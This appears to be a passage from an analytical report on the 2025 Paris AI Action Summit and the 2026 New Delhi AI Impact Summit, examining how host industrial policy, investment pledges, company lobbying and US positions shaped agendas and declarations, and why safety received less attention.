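President Emmanuel Macron decided to host the Paris summit more than a year in advance, soon after Bletchley, and appointed Anne Bouverot as his special envoy to organise it. She had spent 20 years at the telecoms company Orange, then run the mobile operators' association GSMA and the digital identity company Morpho. She also advises technology companies, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Anne Bouverot*. Hogarth and Clifford in Britain also came from the technology business, but as investors in start-ups.

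Five other envoys each led a workstream. The table draws on the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Workstream | Envoy | Who took part in the preparations | What it worked on or produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | More than 200 people | Current AI, a new foundation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers | A network of observatories on AI and jobs |
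| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries | Copyright, infrastructure, sustainable AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | More than 20 states, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies | Cybersecurity, misuse, information manipulation |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with India as co-chair | 70 partners, including states, companies and civil society | How to coordinate existing initiatives |

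A steering committee met five times to set the general direction of the workstreams. The press kit lists about 40 countries and international institutions as members, where the French Foreign Ministry had given a figure of about 30, plus representatives of universities, companies and civil society. More than 700 people joined the working groups from the summer of 2024, and the organisers published the groups' membership. Britain had published nothing comparable about its talks with developers before Bletchley.

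These numbers show no sign that companies dominated the preparations. In the trust workstream, the closest to Bletchley's subject, civil society organisations outnumbered companies by about five to three. But working-group membership is a weak measure of influence if the president and his staff decide what goes on the main stage.

The official programme ran for a week, starting with a scientific conference on 6 February, followed by a cultural weekend. On 10 February, governments, companies, researchers and civil society met at the Grand Palais. That evening Macron invited other leaders and "a few leading figures in artificial intelligence" to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Heads of state and government met in a plenary session the next day, with selected guests from companies, civil society and international organisations. About 100 side events took place in and around the summit.

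### Subjects that Bletchley had left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers mass automation, which Britain had left to other bodies in 2023, and market concentration, which the Bletchley Declaration did not mention. Its priorities include jobs, the environment, access to AI in poorer countries and "avoiding market concentration". It also mentions gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

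Trade unions were not represented at Bletchley or Seoul, but in Paris Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, warned delegates that AI could become another engine of inequality. Axios' *Paris AI summit's high stakes* (2025) reported on the opening day that the agenda was broader than at earlier summits and that people were increasingly worried that little concrete action would follow.

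The environment was a new topic for the summits. The organisers called AI's energy use "untenable", citing a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. On 11 February France launched a coalition for sustainable AI, presented in *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025). The coalition's 37 technology companies included IBM and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. The signatories of the summit statement welcomed an observatory, run with the International Energy Agency, to measure AI's energy use. CSIS found no substantial commitments in the environmental part of the statement.

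The Paris agenda included market power and electricity use, and large AI companies had little to gain from official attention to either. This is evidence against the claim that industry narrowed the agenda. But France had commercial reasons to discuss market concentration. The organisers complained that a few private actors controlled AI and that this threatened the sovereignty of countries without such companies. Most of the dominant companies were American, and France wanted French and European firms to catch up.

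### The €109 billion

Macron closed the first day by announcing €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years. Stargardter of Reuters listed some of the pledges.

| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to €50 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion | AI projects |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | €10 billion in a first phase | A supercomputer running on nuclear power |
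| Digital Realty, a data centre owner | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo, an American asset manager | $5 billion at first | Energy for AI |
| Amazon | More than €1.2 billion | Cloud infrastructure |
| Equinix, a data centre company | €630 million | Data centres around Paris and in Bordeaux |

The United Arab Emirates and Brookfield account for nearly two-thirds of the €109 billion total if the Emirati money reaches its upper limit. Amazon had already pledged its share at a French investment event in May 2024, so not all of the money was new. Mistral, the best-known French developer of AI models, also promised to build a supercomputer, but the Reuters list includes no amount for it.

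Most of these investors own or finance data centres rather than develop leading AI models. Data centres need land, electricity and planning permission, and France was offering all three. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said that officials had identified 35 sites and that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the previous year. The government was also preparing a bill to speed up approval of large data centres.

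In the same speech Macron said he had "got the message" again that day from investors who found Europe too slow. He promised to handle building permits as France had handled the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with one person in charge and a fixed deadline. This is the clearest case at any of the first three summits of a host publicly promising investors something they had just asked for. But the promise was about permits, and it isn't evidence of whether investors wanted less discussion of safety.

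Macron openly urged his listeners to choose Europe and France for AI and said this was "exactly what this summit is about". He left regulation and the public interest for the next day's session with other leaders. The same day as that session, businesses, investors and banks had a separate Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus. The French government also used the event to promote its own programmes, and its *France 2030 : découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025) announced that teams with state-backed AI projects would present their results there.

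Some of the investors later raised their pledges. In 2026 Brookfield increased its planned spending to €30 billion, according to Euronext's *Factbox major investment pledges Choose France summit*, and the Emirati investment company MGX and the French state bank Bpifrance were preparing a second AI site worth about €7.5 billion. The announcements were therefore more than publicity, although the additional spending was still only planned.

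### Corporate money for new institutions

Companies also paid for some of the bodies that France launched at the summit. The most important was Current AI, a foundation that supports open datasets and tools for public use. It started with $400 million, although Bouverot had spoken beforehand of €2.5 billion over five years. Current AI (2025) named seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce and four philanthropic organisations.

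France wanted the foundation partly because so few companies controlled AI, yet Google, one of those companies, was now among the foundation's main backers. Its involvement could make the foundation reluctant to fund projects that compete with Google. But Google could not run the foundation alone, because five of the seven core partners were not companies and nine governments besides France's had some part in the project.

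The philanthropic side also had a conflict of interest. Martin Tisné, an official envoy, led the workstream that designed the foundation. He also heads AI Collaborative, one of the four philanthropic partners, which took a leading part in the foundation.

Another new body, ROOST, develops free tools to detect child sexual abuse material online. Its backers include OpenAI and the gaming platform Roblox. The project was useful, and it let companies announce safety work in Paris without discussing the risks from their most capable models.

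### Pressure for lighter European rules

The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024 and was still working out the details for general-purpose models when the summit opened. Companies used the occasion to ask for lighter regulation. Five days before the summit, Benoît Tabaka of Google France appeared with Bouverot before the foreign affairs committee of the French parliament. He told MPs that unstable European rules, particularly on AI, were holding back investment in data centres, and that investment should pick up once the rules were stable (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025).

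Tabaka named infrastructure, talent, and skills and adoption as Google's main subjects for the summit. In his speech, Macron listed France's priorities as talent, data centres, cooperation between large firms and AI start-ups, and adoption. The close similarity between the lists is poor evidence that one came from the other, because France had been funding AI research and training and promoting wider business use of AI since 2018.

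At the same hearing, Dominique Voynet, a Green MP, raised the technology giants' influence on European regulation. Bouverot did not address that influence in her reply, but said France wanted a "third way" between America and China, based on smaller, open models that use less energy.

The EU AI Champions Initiative, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, ran the largest campaign. According to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025), 20 corporations, investment firms and start-ups backed a plan to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited the pledge in her speech and added €50 billion, for a headline figure of €200 billion. In July 2025, companies in the initiative, including Mistral, asked the Commission to delay important parts of the AI Act by two years.

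Macron backed simpler European rules on the first day, so the companies were asking for something he already favoured. The €109 billion of investment pledges may still have strengthened his case, since he could point to them when arguing for looser regulation.

### Mistral and Cédric O

The French state's closest relationship with an AI company was with Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023. Cédric O, Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised the company from the start and acquired shares in it.

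In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee on generative AI to advise on national strategy and regulation. According to the French government, its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Bouverot, who would later organise the summit. Its members included Tisné, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, and O, a former minister with shares in Mistral.

O also campaigned against strict rules for foundation models in the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding obligations for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The EU eventually adopted binding rules, with exemptions for many openly released models, the kind Mistral had become known for.

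This case comes closer to Wei and colleagues' definition of capture than anything known about Bletchley. Mistral had access to ministers through a former minister, and the French government took a position that helped the company. But Mistral may not have caused that position, and it is debatable whether the position harmed the public. France had wanted strong AI companies of its own since at least 2018, five years before Mistral existed, so its government might have defended a French start-up in Brussels whoever advised it.

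France also favoured national champions in its spending. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, reviewed the country's AI strategy in a November 2025 report available on Vie publique. In 2023 officials cut funding from €25 million to €10 million for a programme to help ordinary firms adopt AI. They preferred to invest in French AI start-ups, which they expected to spread the technology faster. The court considered the resulting support for adoption very modest.

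The week before the summit, Bouverot told MPs that France had to keep supporting its existing firms and help them find customers in business and government. At the summit, Macron praised a new agreement between Mistral and the carmaker Stellantis and urged European companies to buy European AI. Mistral also announced a partnership with the defence company Helsing. By 2026, according to Baxtel, it was a partner in Campus AI, a data centre venture with Nvidia, MGX and Bpifrance. Because Bpifrance is a state investment bank, the French state had become a business partner of Mistral while negotiating EU rules for the company in Brussels.

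This makes it hard to tell lobbying from government policy. Ministers already thought Mistral's success was in the national interest, so the company had little need to persuade them. However, Mistral was only partly independent of the American companies. Tabaka pointed out to MPs that Google and Microsoft both distributed Mistral's models through their data centres.

### What happened to safety

The organisers kept safety in their plans. They described it as "central to trust" in the press kit and promised to take stock of the voluntary commitments that companies had made in Seoul. They also held an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts responded to simulated attacks. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, 2025), published just before the summit, the government announced a national institute to evaluate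 the safety of AI.

The main programme gave a different impression. DGA Group reported that safety panels were removed at the last minute, and CSIS found that leaders played down safety in their speeches. When Macron described a European model of AI on the first day, he mentioned copyright, creativity and the protection of children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, on which the EU had based its approach since 2020.

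Safety comes in the fifth of the summit statement's six numbered paragraphs. There the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and working on transparency. They did not mention loss of control, AI-assisted weapons, or the shared thresholds for severe risks that ministers had agreed in Seoul, nine months earlier, to develop.

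Two EU documents help to date this text. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated to member states on 7 February, is almost identical to the final version, with the safety paragraph already in its final form. All the EU governments had voted to endorse the statement by the previous evening, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). The only substantive change is in the governance paragraph, where the final version replaces a reference to mapping existing rules with a vague sentence about taking note of international discussions.

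Therefore, nobody weakened the safety paragraph during the summit. If companies or the American government got it shortened, they did so before 7 February. Drafts from late 2024 would show whether an earlier version was stronger.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

The American vice president, JD Vance, spoke to the other leaders on 11 February, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. He said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection. He also warned against working with authoritarian governments, which most listeners took to mean China. He left before von der Leyen spoke.

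Vance also warned of regulatory capture, saying that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company. Critics had said much the same around the time of Bletchley, but they wanted rules written without the companies' help, while Vance wanted fewer rules.

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, and at first neither explained why (Business Recorder, *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). A British spokesperson later told the Financial Times that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no exact reason, but according to CSIS it disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

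Britain's stated reason is plausible, since the statement omitted the misuse risks that Britain had made central to the Bletchley summit. But it also suited a government that was reportedly delaying AI legislation to stay close to Washington. Neither Britain nor the United States is known to have refused to sign because a company asked it to.

China signed the summit statement, along with India and most of Europe. The Élysée's list of signatories has 58 numbered countries, but Estonia appears twice. Hugging Face, a French-American platform for sharing open models, was the only AI company on the list. It also included a Latin American internet industry association and two consumer and digital rights organisations.

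### "A missed opportunity"

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the focus on economic growth as a significant change from earlier AI policy. Many people who worked on AI risks were more upset. Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'* (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the statement's language "appeasing words that lack substance" and a step backwards. His institute had urged countries not to sign it.

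Tegmark also blamed the missing signatures on the weak text. That fits Britain's public explanation, but not the reported American objections. A stronger text on safety would probably have appealed even less to Vance.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who had different harms in mind, told Davies that the statement didn't "adequately speak to the sort of real-world risks and harms" that researchers had identified. He wanted more on fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that signatories had "just committed to talking more" on fundamental rights, but she welcomed the work on AI's energy use.

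The complaint also came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that "greater focus and urgency is needed". *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit* thanked the French government for bringing companies, researchers and policymakers together. Amodei wanted the next summit to concentrate on the risks of AI, the coming economic changes and the need for democracies to stay ahead.

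Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, therefore objected to the change that critics attribute to the AI industry. Amodei also had commercial interests at stake. Keeping democracies ahead would mean holding back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the Paris statement favoured "open AI models", which Anthropic does not release. In both years the host's choice of theme benefited some companies at the expense of others, favouring closed developers at Bletchley and Mistral and Hugging Face in Paris.

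Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was happier with the new tone. He acknowledged that AI carried risks but told the summit that the biggest was missing out. Donelan had made almost the same argument to industry guests before Bletchley, so governments already knew it before he spoke in Paris.

Some critics of Bletchley welcomed the shift away from catastrophic risks. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, approved of dropping "safety" rhetoric about existential threats, but they too called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance. Like Tegmark, they wanted governments to do more about AI, but they disagreed with him about which dangers mattered, and neither side got firm commitments in Paris.

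### The organisers' reply and the complaint about access

The French organisers defended the broader agenda as a continuation of the earlier summits. They argued that Bletchley had begun work on a scientific consensus about risk, and that governments now needed to add technical tools and common standards. Bouverot told MPs that the aim was to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. Stieffatre writes in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* that Macron used the second day to call for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and creativity and prevent the use of AI for mass control.

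This is a reasonable defence of adding subjects, but it doesn't explain why the organisers had to give safety less room. They had a whole week and could have kept Bengio's scientific report in the main programme. Governments had commissioned that report at Bletchley, and it came out less than two weeks before the summit.

Civil society groups also complained about access. Hickok and colleagues credit France with using a steering committee and working groups that included civil society, but found that these had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. Bouverot had told MPs the Grand Palais was too small for everyone who wanted to come. More than 500 organisations had attended the five preparatory meetings for civil society, so most of them could expect not to get into the main summit.

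Some side events covered loss of control over AI, a subject the leaders avoided. CSIS described industry and investors looking for business while everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate" summit. France consulted far more people than Britain had, but there is little sign that this gave civil society more say in the final text.

### Companies, French policy or Washington?

The best-documented explanation for the retreat from safety is French industrial policy. Bouverot told MPs that the summit had a "clear economic objective", to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Macron told investors much the same. The audit court's report treats the summit partly as an occasion to promote French AI, and its account of the adoption programme shows that officials preferred to back national champions. All three are official French sources, and none had an obvious reason to exaggerate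 the commercial motive.

The timing also supports this explanation, because the economic theme was in place before the new administration could have asked for it. About a year before Trump won the 2024 election, Macron decided to hold the summit, and the working groups began meeting in summer 2024. When a far-right MP asked whether the "efficient" AI governance on the programme echoed the name of Elon Musk's new government department, Bouverot replied that the organisers had chosen the session titles well over two weeks earlier.

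The change of government in Washington explains Vance's speech and probably the American refusal to sign, but it is a much weaker explanation for the thin safety paragraph. France kept the references to inclusivity and the environment, which Trump's officials reportedly disliked more. If it had shortened the safety paragraph to win Trump's signature, it would presumably have removed those references as well.

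Competition with the United States gave French ministers another reason to put industry first, though they were not obeying Washington. In January, Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in American AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that seemed to rival the best American ones. The chair of the parliamentary hearing opened by mentioning both, and Macron compared his €109 billion with the American figure.

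Company pressure is well documented only on permits and European regulation. Investors complained to Macron about delays, Google told MPs that unstable rules discouraged investment, and O had campaigned against strict rules for foundation models. No published letter or set of minutes shows a company asking France to drop a safety panel or cut the safety paragraph. If one did, any record of it is most likely in the files of Bouverot's team from the weeks when the organisers changed the programme.

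The size of the meeting probably also made a difference. Galissaire, who had experience of such diplomacy, told Davies that large groups of countries tend to agree on the "smallest common denominator". France wanted around 100 countries to attend, including China and, it hoped, the United States. Even a host with no industry to promote would have struggled to get them all to accept thresholds for dangerous AI.

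## New Delhi, 2026: an open summit with a closed day for leaders and executives

India co-chaired the Paris summit, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced his goals for the next one. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organised the AI Impact Summit through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI in the country. The week before the summit, the mission's head, Abhishek Singh, gave three aims in an interview in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. He wanted countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation. He also hoped to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, particularly in poorer countries.

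The organisers grouped the programme under three themes, called "sutras" (people, planet and progress), and set up seven working groups, called "chakras". The table lists the groups' outputs as given in the final declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026).

| Working group | Output |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources |
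| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI uses for other countries to copy |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on workforce development |
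| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

In the declaration, governments "take note of" most of these outputs without promising to use or pay for them.

Outsiders had their best chance to influence this work before the summit. In August 2025 the organisers began accepting proposals for accredited pre-summit events, to be held by the end of January, according to Wired-Gov's *What to Expect from the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Companies, charities, universities and governments could apply, and IndiaAI told them that hosts could play "an active role in shaping the Summit’s deliberations and outcomes".

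Even these events were partly closed. At one that a think tank and the foreign ministry held in December, over 1,200 people attended the public sessions and about 200 the closed ones, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025*. Some hosts also had corporate partners. ORF Middle East's *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists two events in New York with the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, which later made the summit's largest investment pledge. Judging by their titles, the two events were about India at the UN and development aid, so they are weak evidence of lobbying on AI rules.

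### Who could come in

Anyone could register for the summit, and on the second day nearly 200,000 participants overwhelmed the entry system, according to CUTS's *THE TALK* (2026). Computing's *On the ground at India’s AI Impact Summit* described a crowd from all parts of Indian society, including women who had come by bus from rural villages. The exhibition had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries and stayed open for an extra day. Small firms had to pay to take part, and one Bengaluru entrepreneur wrote that his company had paid for its flights, accommodation and booth.

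Open admission was most useful to people who lived nearby, since some Delhi hotel rooms cost $6,000 a night that week. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, pointed out that the dates clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. She still welcomed the end of the invitation-only rule.

Some critics who had not been invited to Bletchley now had a place in the official programme. Access Now, a digital rights group, helped run a session on AI and cybersecurity on 20 February. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, human rights groups and academics, held a side event on AI governance with an Indian university centre. More than 400 people took part. Like the business events, this event relied on sponsors, with tiers from platinum to bronze, according to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India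 AI Impact Summit, 2026*.

### Who organised the sessions

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed who organised the summit's 793 public events. Its founding director, Gupta (2026), reported in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* that central and state government bodies had helped to organise about 40% of them (roughly 320), and multinational companies and industry associations another 35% (about 280).

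Gupta also did what he called a rough keyword analysis. He found that words such as "innovation", "growth", "productivity" and "scale" were common on the agenda, while "human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "bias" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries.

The figures for organisers are more useful than the keyword search. The search seems to compare business words across the whole agenda with rights words in plenary titles, and a session with "scale" in its title could still deal with discrimination. Counting events also has limits, because it gives a side-room workshop the same weight as a plenary with heads of state. Gupta published the results the day before the summit opened, so they describe the planned programme.

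In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Sinha (2026) took the analysis as evidence that talk of "democratisation" had not created more space for rights, privacy or the fair distribution of AI's benefits. Judging by the titles alone, that seems right. But in the same analysis, government bodies come ahead of companies, which fits the view that the host had most control over the programme.

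Gupta went further and described chambers of commerce as both sponsors and "intellectual architects" of the summit. If industry bodies did help to design the programme, that would be agenda-setting as Wei and colleagues use the term. However, he did not name the chambers or give an example of a subject they had added or removed.

### The leaders' day

On 19 February the organisers closed the venue to the public for Modi's visit. Modi, French president Emmanuel Macron and UN secretary-general António Guterres addressed the opening ceremony. Right after Macron's speech, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had 15 minutes to announce voluntary promises by AI companies, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

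Modi then posed for a photograph with company heads, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, according to the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026). They stood in a row holding hands, but Altman and Amodei, who were next to each other, did not join hands. Hickok and colleagues noted that most of the executives came from large American companies and that all were men.

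In the evening Modi chaired a round table of chief executives on investment, joint research and supply chains. Some American executives also met Indian leaders separately, according to *India's AI Trajectory* (2026) by The Asia Group, a consultancy that advises companies. Gupta had objected in advance that labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no forum of similar standing. He argued that the format put multinational companies on a par with sovereign governments.

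The organisers closed the day to the general public, not just to civil society, plausibly to protect more than 20 heads of state. They still admitted executives, and could presumably have admitted a few union leaders or researchers too, as Britain had admitted three civil society representatives to the second day at Bletchley. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes closed talks between governments and industry as a regular feature of the summits.

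Alanoca and Okolo argue that company claims go unchallenged when critics are absent. They cite Altman's remark at the summit that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which they consider a misleading way to play down AI's electricity use. They also report that the only all-women panel, where Nelson spoke, was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. Academics had a separate research symposium on 18 February, the day before the leaders met. Hickok and colleagues complain that such discussions had little connection to the decisions, however many people took part.

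### Investment pledges

Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. The table lists the main pledges, as reported by The Asia Group and by Nolan (2026) in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | AI and data infrastructure over seven years |
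| Adani Group | $100 billion | Data centres running on renewable power, by 2035 |
| Microsoft | $50 billion | AI across poorer countries by 2030, including earlier pledges |
| Google | $15 billion | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam, already announced |
| Yotta, with Nvidia | $2–3 billion | About 21,000 chips for an Indian cloud service |
| India Deep Tech Alliance | $1 billion | Start-ups, over three years |
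| Group led by Blackstone | $600 million | A controlling stake in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company |
| Qualcomm Ventures | $150 million | Indian start-ups |

The timescales don't match Vaishnaw's figure. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, together they would invest only a little over $50 billion in two years. Microsoft's money is for many countries, and Google's was not new.

The two largest pledges came from Indian conglomerates, whereas foreign investors had provided most of the money announced in Paris. The American AI developers also had commercial reasons to attend. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market. OpenAI became the first customer of the new data centre business of the Indian company TCS.

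Sinha concluded that France and India had treated their summits as trade events. Mozilla was less troubled and considered it normal for a host to seek deals while investors were visiting. Singh had stated the commercial aim openly, so the trade fair can be explained without hidden lobbying. India had also published very light guidelines on AI governance in the run-up to the summit, so the pledges cannot have caused that policy, though the hope of attracting them may have.

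### A declaration finished before the summit

The ministry now lists 92 endorsements, from 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the text, as did China.

The declaration's wording was largely settled before the summit opened on 16 February. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost word for word the final version. Three days later, EU officials circulated the text for endorsement in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). None of the 600,000 recorded participants, including the executives at Modi's round table, therefore changed the wording at the summit, and any company influence must have come earlier.

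Civil society groups had made their requests in time. The Global Network Initiative published an open letter, endorsed by more than 80 organisations and experts, asking governments to put human rights at the centre of AI governance. Other groups wanted enforceable rules or action on severe risks. The table compares the main requests with the text.

| Request | What governments endorsed |
|---|---|
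| Human rights at the centre | No mention of human rights |
| Binding safeguards and accountability | Ten uses of the word "voluntary", and no way to check progress |
| Action on severe risks, including loss of control | A general sentence on security, and a voluntary collection of tools |
| A leading role for the UN | "International cooperation and multistakeholder engagement", with no mention of the UN |
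| Less concentration of computing power and data | A voluntary charter on access, with nothing on who owns them |

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) complained that world leaders had praised India's technology while the summit glossed over that technology's effects on rights. Amnesty's research had linked facial recognition and automated welfare systems in India to discrimination and exclusion. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding human* (2026) noted that Amnesty had warned in 2024 that flawed data and too little human oversight could deprive people of essential benefits.

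These examples suggest that the Indian government had its own reasons to avoid the subject of human rights, which would have invited scrutiny of its own systems. Five days before the summit, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) had accused the government of presiding over AI-enabled surveillance and repression. Companies that sell such systems also benefit when rights go unmentioned, but the omission is weak evidence that they asked for it. The text could have mentioned human rights and still drawn many signatories, since India and China had both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called human rights critically important.

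The declaration also omits the words "safety" and "risk". The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", yet none of this reached the official outcome.

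Industry pressure does not obviously explain this either. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, according to Transformer. Singh, by contrast, said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that the worst had not happened in the past two years, though he insisted that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion.

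One phrase in the section on security does favour companies: governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", alongside technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The phrase about voluntary measures was already in the draft of 10 February. Earlier drafts, and governments' comments on them, would help to show whether a company proposed it or officials wrote it to suit the US government.

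### What the companies promised

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were a separate document. The Asia Group names 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The list does not include Mistral or xAI, which had both signed in Seoul, or any Chinese company.

The participants promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems by the next summit, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve the testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the second promise leaves companies "flexibility" in their tools and methods.

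The first promise began as a request from the host, modelled on what one company was already doing. Singh told Transformer before the summit that he wanted companies to share usage data with governments, much as Anthropic already published it, so that officials could plan retraining. He described getting their agreement as a "work in progress". Governments had also modelled their request for safety frameworks in Seoul on existing company practice.

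The second promise, on languages, is the best evidence that civil society had some influence in New Delhi. The Global Network Initiative took part in two of the summit's expert groups and reports that it helped to shape the commitment. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits years of research and advocacy. Both accounts come from people with an interest in showing that their work mattered. But Jhalak Kakkar, one of the four people who wrote the second account, also co-wrote the article with Hickok that criticises civil society's lack of influence, so she was not inclined to flatter the organisers.

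The request was also easy for companies to accept. Better performance in Indian languages helps them sell to Indian customers, and neither promise requires them to delay a model or let an outsider inspect it. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop development in extreme cases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

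### Brazil had a seat too

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil argued in New Delhi for a larger UN role and against the power of a few technology companies. When few people control algorithms and infrastructure, he told the summit, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) traces this position to Brazil's leadership of the G20 in 2024 and of the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, when BRICS leaders called on the UN to take the lead on global AI rules.

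Brazil had far better access than any charity. President Lula spoke to the other leaders, and Brazil co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI with Japan. Before the summit, Transformer reported that this group would deliver a "global governance framework for AI" as well as the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration contains the commons and a voluntary guidance note, but no framework of that name. Lula was reportedly reluctant to endorse the declaration, but he did.

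The US government is a more likely obstacle than the companies. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected centralised global oversight of AI in his speech. American officials had reportedly disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, but they endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left out the UN. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

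India also had reasons to accommodate the Americans. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. In an addition to that agreement, India and the United States promised "pro-innovation" regulation that puts growth ahead of restrictions. That promise was more useful to AI companies than anything in the declaration, and the two governments made it alongside the summit.

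Brazil signed agreements with India on critical minerals and digital cooperation, and the two countries set a $20 billion trade target. After his speech, Lula met Pichai, whose company was among those he had criticised, and talked about attracting data centres to Brazil.

### The case for a summit about access

The Indian government argues, in response to its critics, that most of the world has more urgent problems with AI than loss of control. Its magazine, New India Samachar (2026), presented the declaration as a step towards "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. During the summit Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund on AI. Indian developers released models that work in 22 Indian languages, and the government announced plans to add 20,000 advanced chips to a public computing service that had 38,000.

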